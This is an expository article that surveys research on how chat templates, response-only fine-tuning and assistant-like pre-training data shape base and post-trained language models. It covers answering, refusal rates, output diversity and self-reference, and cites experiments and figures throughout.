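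Modern templates have also loosened the two-party format. OpenAI's template has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The assistant can write several messages in a row, such as one with its reasoning, one that calls a search tool and one with the answer. Qwen's template stays closer to the two-party format by presenting a tool's results as a special kind of user message.

A developer who leaves out the template and types "User:" and "Assistant:" gives the model a format it had less training on. Most open models can handle this to some extent, according to O'Reilly, but they vary in how often they still answer.

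### Training on the assistant's turns only

In supervised fine-tuning, developers commonly show the model whole conversations but train it only to predict the assistant's side. If *t*ᵢ is the *i*th token, the loss is

*L* = −Σᵢ *δ*ᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where *δ*ᵢ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's reply and 0 for everything else. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, offers this as a setting. For the greeting, the model reads "Hello" and uses it to predict the reply, but its training neither rewards nor penalises the probability it gives to "Hello". The closing marker has to count as part of the reply, or the model would get no practice in stopping. OpenAI recommends ending training examples with the return marker.

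This could leave an assistant poor at writing the user's side. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 post-trained models answer a question and then continue under the user's label. A language model judged whether each continuation reacted to anything specific in the conversation, and with greedy decoding they rarely did. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of a set of school maths problems, but five of the eight Qwen3.5 models never wrote a genuine follow-up on those problems. Many repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. Sampling at temperature 1 raised the follow-up rate for the 27-billion-parameter version from 0% to 22%, so the model could produce plausible user turns, but they weren't the most likely text.

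The study had no base models for comparison, and Thomas's small base model also repeated the user's question under greedy decoding, so training only on the assistant's side may not be the cause. When Shekkizhar and colleagues gave a 2-billion-parameter model extra training in collaboration, it produced more follow-ups, even though that training still targeted only the assistant's replies.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained Llama models to play the user, starting from either base or instruction-tuned versions. Overall, the base versions made better simulated users. Assistants that were only prompted to play a user were worst at the opening message, where there is no earlier turn to react to. This suggests that post-training makes the user's role harder to recover, at least in these models.

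### How much post-training has to teach

If three examples can get a base model to answer, most of what answering requires must come from pre-training. Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence by having the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they checked what the base model would have chosen after the same text. On average, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and often involved words such as "Hello", "Thank" and "However".

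The percentages make the models look more alike than they would if each wrote alone, because the base model always continued from the chat model's earlier words. After "Thank you for asking! The", the text is plainly an answer, and the base model can continue it as one. The base model might never have written that opening itself, and a few early tokens can decide what kind of document follows.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, raise another objection, that a small difference in behavior may still be hard to produce. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which of the other 5% to change could be very hard. They tested how simple the change from base model to assistant is by removing parts of the usual training.

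They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on only the 1,030 responses in a dataset called LIMA, leaving the user's turn blank. For comparison, they trained the same models on the full pairs of instructions and responses. A language model then judged which version of each model gave better answers, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two versions were equally good.

Llama and OLMo models fine-tuned on responses alone, without the matching questions, won 43.3% and 43.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% and 4.7% for the base models without this fine-tuning. Some LIMA responses begin by rephrasing the question, but removing those openings barely changed OLMo's result. Replacing "user" and "assistant" in Llama's template with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" lowered its win rate only to 41.8%.

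The base models could already match questions with answers. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability of an instruction's correct response with that of a response to a different instruction. The correct response was more probable 80.4% of the time under base Llama 2 and 77.4% of the time under the instruction-tuned version. But a base model can rank a good answer above a bad one and still give both a tiny probability, because other continuations, such as another question or the rest of a web page, are more likely. Training on responses makes answers in general more likely, and the existing ranking helps to select the right one.

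Next, the team trained on pairs from a single narrow task, with these results.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B, win rate (%) | OLMo 7B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only to write poems could explain in ordinary prose how US states got their names. A model trained on recipes answered the same question with a hyphenated list, like a list of ingredients. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered nearly everything with a game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with the same few moves, which makes the start of the response almost certain whatever the question.

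Finally, they did without training altogether. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token *w* after text *x* by a score from three handwritten rules:

*p*(*w*|*x*) ∝ *p*_base(*w*|*x*) · *p*_rules(*w*|*x*).

One rule gradually raised the chance of stopping as the answer got longer, another penalised repeated tokens, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Llama 2 with these rules won 24.4% of the time. Removing the stopping rule lowered the win rate most, to 10.4%, so much of the gain came from getting the model to end its reply. The answers were still often weak, and the researchers had adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of questions.

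An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently ran the first of these experiments in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* and called the method Response Tuning. They trained four newer base models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on the responses from three datasets of about 1,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples. Averaged over the datasets, people found 84% of the smallest model's answers acceptable and 90% of those from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

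For Llama 3.1 8B, human raters also compared answers from the response-only models with those from a model trained on full pairs. They called a tie in 72% to 82% of cases, preferred the response-only model in 4% to 7%, and preferred the model trained on pairs in 13% to 21%. Counting a tie as half a win gives the response-only models 43% to 46%, close to the figures from Hewitt and colleagues. When raters preferred the model trained on pairs, it was often because its answer had a more suitable format.

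An and colleagues then added refusals to the training responses, without the dangerous requests that had prompted them. The models still learned to refuse dangerous requests, almost as often as models also trained on the requests, though this took more examples. A model can infer the request from a reply that explains why the assistant can't help with a weapon.

The result also holds for prompts. An and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL, and its scores barely changed. Zhao and colleagues had already found much the same on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.94 with answers alone and 6.99 with full examples. Questions without answers lowered the score to 5.90, below the 6.52 it got with no examples, because a list of unanswered questions is good evidence that another question comes next.

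These experiments show that a small change is enough to produce answers, but ordinary post-training may change more. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which compares how base and instruction-tuned models handle repeated information, reports that tuning shifts the default from automatic to controlled processing, terms borrowed from psychology. It also cites earlier evidence that instruction tuning alters models' internal representations. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same example data, fine-tuning matched prompting on first turns but did clearly better on second turns. Both response-only studies mainly tested single questions, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can sustain a conversation.

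### Specifying a document when no conversation is wanted

A transcript is one way to show a base model what kind of text to write. For a letter, a review or a story, the prompt can instead be the beginning of that document. A request such as "Write a letter to Margaret" is less reliable, because in the training data it might come from a list of school exercises, and the model might write another exercise instead of the letter.

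In the greeting example, suppose the prompt puts a date and "Dear Margaret," above "Hello", and that such an opening has a likelihood of 0.1 in letters, 0.005 in fiction and 0.0005 in the other kinds. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.025 for letters, 0.00075 for fiction and 0.0003 for the rest together. The probability of a letter rises from 25% to about 96%, even though the prompt doesn't ask for one.

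A fuller prompt leaves less open than a single greeting. A prompt for a restaurant review could start with the name of a newspaper's food section, which sets the genre. A headline such as "A warm welcome at the Harbour Kitchen" gives the subject and suggests a favourable verdict. A byline and date make some styles and periods more likely than others. A well-known critic's name may bring in that critic's habits, while an invented name has little effect unless a line about the writer follows it. The first two or three sentences matter most for tone because they give the model a vocabulary, tense and level of detail to continue.

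These details should look as they would in a real document. A headline in the usual place is good evidence of a newspaper article, but a list headed "Genre, Title, Author" may look more like a library catalogue or a form. The details should also be consistent with one another. Careless spelling under a national newspaper's name makes it unclear whether the text is an edited article or a reader's comment. Thomas's introduction to the helpful bot is also a frame of this kind, and GPT-2's failure with it shows that a weak model may not use a good description.

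The prompt also has to allow for an ending. A base model may produce an end-of-document token after the review, or it may move on to the next item on the newspaper's page. A length limit keeps the text from running on but can cut it off mid-sentence. A stop string works better if the document has a predictable close. For the letter to Margaret, the software could stop at the sender's name, if the name doesn't appear earlier in the letter.

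## Why recent base models already act partly like assistants

Some recent base models answer questions even when the prompt has no speaker labels or sample exchanges. One is Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which the University of New Mexico project rejected because its outputs read so much like an assistant's. It had no assistant training, but its pre-training data probably included a good deal of assistant-like text.

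Assistant-like text enters pre-training data by three routes. Web crawls pick up the chatbot output that people have posted since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers use language models to rewrite documents as questions and answers. In the last stage of pre-training, many also add instruction data, the kind of requests and responses used in supervised fine-tuning.

### Chatbot text on the web

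In the first route, text written by assistants enters the training data without the developer choosing to include it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cannot rule out that the training data of the Llama and Mistral base models also contained such text, so it relies mainly on an older OpenAI base model, davinci-002. It compares this model to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of fallout.

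One symptom is that a base model may name the wrong company as its maker. Lin, one of the researchers behind URIAL, released a demo that lets people chat with base models through that prompt, and reported that the base version of Llama 3 8B, which Meta built, often claims OpenAI built it. The mistake makes sense as a continuation, because a web page on which an assistant names its maker is quite likely to be quoting ChatGPT. But the observation is informal, and Lin gave no rate. URIAL's sample answers also imitate commercial chatbots, which may itself make the model more likely to name OpenAI.

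### Synthetic questions and answers

The second route is deliberate and can involve trillions of tokens. For Arcee's Trinity Large model, a data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text as part of a 20-trillion-token collection. About 6.5 trillion of them came from rephrasing web documents, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). One method turned pages into question-answer pairs, but others changed the style or condensed the information, so only part of the 6.5 trillion is in question-and-answer form. The practice dates back to at least 2024, when the *Phi-4 Technical Report* described a second phase of pre-training for Microsoft's Phi-4 that consisted mainly of synthetic tokens.

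Training on pages rewritten this way makes a model more likely to follow a question with an answer. But the pages don't have to mention an assistant, and they contain little about who is answering or how that character treats people.

### Instruction data at the end of pre-training

Developers often finish pre-training with a shorter stage on selected data, called mid-training. For the models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), this stage used about 60 billion tokens, and 30% of them were "general chat", which includes multi-turn dialogue and instruction-following. The models were therefore trained on about 18 billion tokens of assistant-like text before post-training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes three mid-training stages, all with question-answer and instruction data, in which ordinary pre-training text falls from 13% to 9% of the mix. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026),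 90% of the first mid-training mixture is new data, and the developers used various open models to rewrite material and solve tasks for this mixture.

Some researchers include instruction data from the beginning of training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), 9.6% of the tokens in the small models' training data came from Tulu and Flan, two instruction datasets.

Much smaller shares could still change how a model continues a bare question, because ordinary documents seldom begin with one. Suppose that one ordinary document in 1,000 opens with a question of the relevant kind and that 20% of those go straight on to answer it. Suppose also that every instruction example is a question followed by an answer. If instruction examples make up a share *s* of all documents, the formula for kinds of document gives

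*p*(answer | question) = [*s* + 0.001 × 0.2 × (1 − *s*)] / [*s* + 0.001 × (1 − *s*)].

With no instruction examples in its training data, the model answers 20% of the time. The model answers 60% of the time if one document in 1,000 is an instruction example, and 93% of the time if one in 100 is. These figures are invented, and the formula ignores the order in which the model sees its data. The effect on "Hello" would probably be smaller, since few instruction examples consist of a greeting.

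### Testing base models with bare questions

The clearest test of this behaviour comes from research on reasoning. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the base models used in such work could already do. They used six models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters.

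Each model received 500 competition problems from the MATH training set in three formats. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers. It then gives the question after "User:" and ends with "Assistant:" and a tag that opens the thinking. The Qwen-Math template uses Qwen's chat markers and a system prompt with an instruction to reason step by step. The third format is the question alone.

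GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response was an attempt to answer the question. Incomplete or wrong answers counted, but irrelevant or random text did not.

All three Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the questions without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate without one, so Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. Both DeepSeek models and Llama answered more often with the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base is by far the largest of the six models, so lack of ability can't explain its low rate. Its training data included chatbot answers from the web but no synthetic text added on purpose, so chatbot answers from the web may have a fairly weak effect on their own. Six models from three developers are too few to settle this.

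A template also reduced the accuracy of the two Qwen maths models. The table gives their average scores, in per cent, on five maths benchmarks with greedy decoding.

| Prompt format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Qwen's developers used question-answer pairs from a chat model in pre-training Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question *q* to its answer *o* and trained the model to predict the whole text, maximising log *p*(*q*, *o*). The training text would then have included many questions followed immediately by an answer, with no label in between. This would explain why even Qwen's own template lowers the scores.

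A further experiment gives the idea some support. The team took a Llama 3.2 3B model that had already been given extra maths training and trained it on joined pairs. Its average score fell from 6.0% to 0.14%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 20.7%, compared with 14.8% for the version trained without the pairs. If the 0.14% was measured with the R1 template, which the team used for the reinforcement learning, the drop resembles the collapse of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same template. A more direct test would be to give this Llama model bare questions and count how many it answers.

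Maths problems also make a base model more likely to answer, because textbooks and homework sites often print a solution right after a problem. The judge also accepted any attempt at a solution. A model that answers every bare maths question might still continue "Hello" as a letter or a video transcript.

### Refusals

Base models can refuse harmful requests without post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They put each request in an assistant transcript and left the reply for the model to write. They counted an output as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

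Chatbot text on the web can't be the whole explanation. Meta collected the web pages for LLaMA 1 before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, yet the model refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas those of Qwen and Gemma often read like a chatbot's. A commenter on the post reported that Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests after plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. When a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant came first, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

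One likely reason base models refuse some requests is that the label "assistant" suggests a certain kind of character. One commenter on Kissane and colleagues' post thought a base model would predict fewer scruples from a character labeled "henchman". Pre-training data can also make refusals more likely in other ways. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, which leaves fewer examples of people complying with dangerous requests. The exact refusal rates deserve little weight, because small changes to a prompt can alter a base model's output considerably and responses were scored only on their opening phrases.

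In the same experiment, the Qwen base model handled Qwen's chat template without trouble, although Alibaba's guide describes its base models as unfamiliar with it. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's template, so the researchers had to modify the template. Qwen 1.5 may have been pre-trained on instruction data, which could explain the difference. Its pre-training data is not public, but its successor's included instruction data.

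### Base models that avoid assistant text

Microsoft AI took the opposite approach. Its June 2026 paper *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that the developers used no text generated by language models in the 30 trillion tokens of pre-training. The 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training came from the same collection. The team ran web pages through a detector for AI-written text, inspected the results and removed domains that contained a lot of it. They also excluded public training datasets and sites that host them, such as Hugging Face. When a language model helped extract text from web pages, it could only keep or delete passages.

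Microsoft says that pre-training and mid-training "do not specify how the model should behave", so it began reinforcement learning with prompts in DeepSeek's R1 template. The team later fine-tuned the model on its own successful outputs, reformatted for Microsoft's chat template, and continued training.

Some assistant text may still remain in the training data. The web pages run to September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and removing whole domains would leave in any assistant transcript quoted on a mostly human-written site. Microsoft AI also kept question-and-answer forums, where people respond to one another much as an assistant would.

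Arcee's announcement, *Trinity Large*, says most "base" releases have some instruction data "baked in". For researchers who want a model without any, Arcee also released TrueBase, a copy of Trinity Large saved after 10 trillion tokens, before the final reduction in learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). TrueBase has seen no instruction data, so it avoids the third route. But the training mix included the synthetic web text from the first phase, so TrueBase has probably been affected by the second route, through many pages rewritten as questions and answers.

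Training only on old text avoids all three. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a base model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. To turn it into an assistant without introducing modern language, they built training responses from passages in the old documents. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 responses, and people checked them for anachronisms. A fine-tuned copy of TypewriterLM then wrote questions for many more responses, giving 287,860 pairs after filtering.

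Even this model's training data included people answering questions, in court proceedings, parliamentary debates and literary dialogues, but it contained no chatbot text. The model is also much weaker than current ones. It scores 43.3% on an easy science test, while the smaller Qwen3-4B base model scores 77.4%. Comparing the two would therefore mix the effect of assistant text with a large difference in ability.

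### What a comparison with the assistant measures

Researchers often estimate the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with its assistant. Let *a* be how often the assistant shows some behaviour, *b* how often its actual base model does, and *b*₀ the rate for an otherwise identical base model that had never seen assistant text. Then

*a* − *b*₀ = (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *b*₀).

The comparison measures only *a* − *b*. If assistant text in pre-training has already made the behaviour more common, *b* − *b*₀ is positive and the comparison understates what post-training would add to a model without such text. For example, the Qwen2.5 base model already answers bare maths questions 100% of the time (*b* = 100%), so the comparison can't show any increase from post-training.

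It is unclear how much assistant text in the training data affects a base model's refusal rate. The measured difference between the post-trained model (90%) and the base model (48%) is 42 percentage points. If the base model had seen no assistant text, the difference would be 77 points if it refused as rarely as Pythia, but about 40 if it refused as often as LLaMA 1. Pythia and LLaMA 1 are also weaker than recent models, which may affect how often they refuse.

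A poorly chosen template causes the opposite error. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, and given suitable training questions, it reached about 40% on the benchmarks with any of the three formats. That is about 32 points above the base model's score with the R1 template (7.9%), but only about 7 points above its score with the question alone (33.1%). Most of the 32-point gain made up for damage done by the template. A fair comparison needs to test the base model both with and without a template.

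Llama 2's pre-training data ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT transcripts can't explain why Hewitt and colleagues needed so little training to make it answer. The newer base models that An and colleagues used, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, may have learned some assistant behavior from such transcripts during pre-training.

Arcee's releases allow a closer comparison because TrueBase, the finished base model and a lightly post-trained chat model all come from the same training run. Testing all three on the same sparse prompts could show how much assistant behaviour appears before post-training. Differences between TrueBase and the finished base model could still come from any instruction data added between them, the seven trillion extra tokens or the final reduction in learning rate.

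## What assistants write when the chat format is removed

Speaker labels can make a base model reply. The reverse experiment removes the chat template from a post-trained assistant, so the model receives only the text of the prompt, without markers showing that a user wrote it or that the assistant speaks next. The model should go back to continuing documents if post-training taught it to reply only inside the template, but keep replying if post-training changed how it treats all text.

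In experiments, assistants prompted without the chat template mostly write documents, but their output still differs from a base model's. Part of the difference may arise because the input is unfamiliar. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every stage of post-training relies on the template's formatting, so a bare prompt is unlike most of what the model was trained on during post-training.

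### Sixteen assistants without a template

Kwon and Zou ran a large test of this kind on 16 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, two came from DeepSeek, five from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers wrote 36 short prompts that name no subject, six in each of six styles.

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversational opening | "Actually," |
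| Start of step-by-step reasoning | "Let's break this down." |
| Statement | "I want to talk about something." |
| Question | "Shall we explore something?" |
| Opening of an article or paper | "This article presents" |
| Punctuation | "?" |

For each text, the software picked one of the prompts at random, and the model wrote up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1. Each model produced 16,000 texts, for a total of 256,000. The larger gpt-oss model then labelled the subject of every text, and Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% that it couldn't label.

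Most of the texts were coherent. The printed examples include a story scene by Llama, a religious passage with Bible verses by DeepSeek and an introduction to a teaching module by Qwen. All three could be web pages. In the gpt-oss example, the model works through a programming contest problem, trying one approach after another. This text looks more like the private reasoning the model normally writes before an answer.

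The families differed considerably in what they wrote about. The last column of this table shows how many of the looping outputs, as a share, contained phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know".

| Family | Programming and maths (%) | Religion (%) | Programming texts at advanced or expert level (%) | Loops with chat phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 51.7 | under 0.05 | 68.2 | 26.9 |
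| DeepSeek | 19.9 | 4.6 | 56.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen | 22.7 | 2.6 | 35.7 | 27.8 |
| Llama | Lowest of the four | 1.9 | 27.6 | 14.6 |

Programming made up 27.1% of gpt-oss's texts and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most common subjects were literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. The exact shares depend on the labelling model. Three labellers gave the same subject only 63% of the time, but all three put more than half of gpt-oss's texts in programming or mathematics.

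The topic also depended on the prompt's style. The assistants wrote about medicine and biology more often after openings such as "This article presents", and about mathematics and programming more often after conversational openings, reasoning prompts and punctuation marks. In this respect they still behaved like base models, which infer the kind of document from its first few words.

It is harder to tell how much of each family's preference came from post-training. Kwon and Zou tested no base models, so Llama's tendency to write about literature or DeepSeek's to write about religion could reflect the pre-training data. The case for post-training is strongest for gpt-oss, because code made up a much smaller share of the output of LLaMA-1 65B and OLMo 3 in *LLMSurgeon* than it did of gpt-oss's output. However, the two studies sorted text differently, one by source and the other by subject.

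In 2025, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, generated ten million samples from gpt-oss-20b with no prompt at all. He reported in a social media thread that they resembled neither web text nor ordinary chat, a description that also fits the contest problem above. But OpenAI warns in *gpt-oss*, its guide to the models, that they won't work correctly outside their own chat format. Both sets of gpt-oss samples were generated without that format, so they may give an exaggerated picture of the model's training data.

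### Chat phrases in the loops

About 6.8% of the texts in Kwon and Zou's experiment degenerated into repetition (1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen). Once a loop began, it nearly always continued to the output limit. Loops tended to begin late, on average about 3,000 characters into DeepSeek's affected texts, 6,300 into Qwen's and 6,900 into gpt-oss's.

Some of the text the models repeated was conversational. One gpt-oss text kept offering further help and wishing someone a fantastic day, although nobody had asked the model anything. Qwen's polite loops often included emojis, while those of gpt-oss never did. A DeepSeek loop contained a maths question and its solution in a data format for sharing chatbot conversations, with one entry labelled "human" and the other "gpt".

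These phrases suggest that an assistant's habits can appear without the chat template. They are weak evidence by themselves, because the search also counted "thank" and "best regards", which are common in ordinary letters, and because recent base models may produce chatbot phrases too.

### The same prompts inside the template

Kwon and Zou found that, with the standard template, the models often replied briefly, asking what the user wanted. For example, a model given "Let's think step by step." might ask what the user would like to think through. This question makes sense only if the text is a message from someone with a purpose they haven't yet explained. The paper doesn't report how often any of the 16 models asked such questions.

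Assistants can treat even a long passage as a message. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which used language models to continue English and Czech texts, the assistants tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it unless a system prompt asked them to continue it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 wrote text resembling post-training data when the prompt contained no message and little more than the chat template's tokens for opening a user's turn.

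Kwon and Zou also tested a prompt with a clear task, "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 50 responses from each of 14 models, with and without the chat template. With the template, most responses compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, responses also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. They plotted the difference but didn't quantify it.

### How the template affects variety

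*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) measured the same effect in five post-trained models on nine tasks. Three tasks asked the model to explain something or give everyday facts, three to complete a story, and three to produce a news item or name a travel destination or a book. The study compared responses to the full chat template with responses to the plain instruction, all sampled at temperature 1.

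For the first six tasks, they took 512 prompts and collected ten responses to each. They converted every response into a vector **e**, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

*D* = average of [1 − cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ)]

over all pairs of responses to the same prompt, then averaged across prompts. Two responses with nearly the same meaning have a cosine close to 1 and add almost nothing to the score. For the other three tasks, they collected 1,024 responses and had GPT-4o extract one topic, place or title from each. The score is based on entropy, −Σ *P*(*e*) log *P*(*e*), where *P*(*e*) is the share of responses with label *e*. It rises as the responses spread more evenly over more labels.

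The table shows results for five of the tasks, with the template's score first and the plain instruction's second. In CommonGen, the model writes a sentence containing given words, and in ROCStory, it completes a short story. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Model | CommonGen | ROCStory | News | Travel | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 1.31 / 2.50 | 1.49 / 4.03 |
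| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.17 / 0.22 | 3.87 / 3.73 | 4.45 / 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.37 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 1.02 / 3.37 | 4.30 / 4.09 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.47 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 2.51 / 2.89 | 2.29 / 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.37 | 0.07 / 0.15 | 1.65 / 3.23 | 2.61 / 4.34 |

The plain instruction gave more varied responses than the chat template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The four exceptions were Llama on CommonGen, Tulu on travel, and Qwen on news and books, where the template scored higher by about 10% at most. The difference was much larger for stories, with every model scoring 1.4 to 2.2 times as high on ROCStory without the template.

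To find out which part of the template was responsible, Yun and colleagues tried four formats on three of the models and three tasks.

| Format | What surrounds the instruction |
|---|---|
| Full template | The model's own special tokens and role names |
| Fake template | The same layout with invented, meaningless markers |
| Minimal dialogue | Only the words "user:" and "assistant:" |
| Plain instruction | Nothing |

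The plain instruction produced the most variety, minimal dialogue produced much less, and the full and fake templates produced the least. Special tokens can't explain the whole effect, because the two ordinary words in the minimal dialogue were enough to remove much of the variety. The same two words can turn a base model's continuation into a reply, so any sign of a conversation probably triggers the assistant's usual way of answering. Qwen's results are harder to interpret because its full and fake templates also included a system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant, which the simpler formats left out.

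The narrowing starts early in the response. Yun and colleagues calculated the entropy of the models' next-token probabilities at each of the first 50 tokens after each of 128 instructions. Entropy was lower with the template, including at the start, where Lin and colleagues had found that Llama 2's chat and base versions differed most.

Raising the temperature increased variety in both formats, but by less with the template. Asking for variety had mixed results. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the template's score for news from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the plain instruction's 1.68, but lowered its score for books from 2.15 to 0.95.

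A high diversity score doesn't mean that the responses are good, or even that they answer the prompt. A model that ignores a request for a news item and writes ten unrelated documents will look very diverse. Yun and colleagues checked quality on a Llama 3.2 3B model they had fine-tuned themselves, using a reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each question. The template won more often than the plain instruction at every number of answers. This model also had two larger exceptions to the main result. The template raised its score from 3.54 to 4.21 on travel and from 3.66 to 4.41 on books.

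Other parts of the format may have little effect on variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) stopped OLMo 3's reasoning models from writing out their reasoning, but the final answers did not become more varied. They attribute the lost variety to how training changed the models' weights.

### Between a base model and an assistant

The chat template triggers the assistant's reply, but removing it doesn't turn the assistant back into its base model. Showing this requires scores for the base model, the assistant without a template and the assistant with one. Yun and colleagues report all three for Llama 3.2 3B on six benchmarks. The table gives the scores in per cent.

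| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 26.2 | 23.9 | 39.4 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 18.0 | 16.5 | 30.9 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC273) | 81.7 | 79.1 | 74.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 25.6 | 30.5 | 16.5 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 54.1 | 48.8 | 48.7 |

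On the first four benchmarks, removing the template brought the score most of the way back to the base model's, whether fine-tuning had raised or lowered it. This is the best evidence that the template acts as a switch. But on MMLU, the model lost about five points through fine-tuning and didn't regain them without the template. On programming, the fine-tuned model scored higher without the template than it did with it, and higher than the base model. The model had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the results may understate how much a commercial assistant retains without the template.

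An instruction without a chat template can still bring out what a model learned in fine-tuning, provided that the fine-tuning also left out the template. Yun and colleagues trained another copy of the base model on the same instructions with no chat formatting. Given plain prompts, it scored 43.6% on GSM8K and 31.4% on IFEval, slightly above the model trained and tested with the template.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, ran the three conditions on eight matched pairs of base and post-trained models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A language model judged how strongly each output referred to the model itself, on a scale from 0 to 2. If *b* is the base model's score, *i*₀ the assistant's score without the template and *i*_T its score with the template, then

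*s* = (*i*₀ − *b*) / (*i*_T − *b*)

is the share of the total change that is already present without the template. The last column of the table works this out from Maczan's averages.

| Kind of prompt | Base | Assistant, no template | Assistant, template | Share present without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the model itself | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 47% |
| Unusual, such as explaining itself to aliens | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 20% |
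| Leaves the model free to write anything | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 8% |

The behaviour depended more on the template when the prompt did less to imply that an assistant was present. A question about the model's own workings already suggests that an assistant should answer. After open prompts such as "There is no user request. Generate.", assistants without a template referred to themselves hardly more than base models did. A bare greeting is probably closer to these open prompts, but Maczan didn't test greetings and used only ten prompts of each kind, and self-reference is only one part of how an assistant behaves.

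When asked about themselves, assistants without the chat template claimed to have feelings or similar experiences in 15% of outputs, more often than either base models (5.5%) or assistants with the template (1%). As expected, their rate of denying an inner life, with statements such as "I'm just a language model", fell between the other two, at 36% compared with 12% for base models and 53% for assistants with the template.

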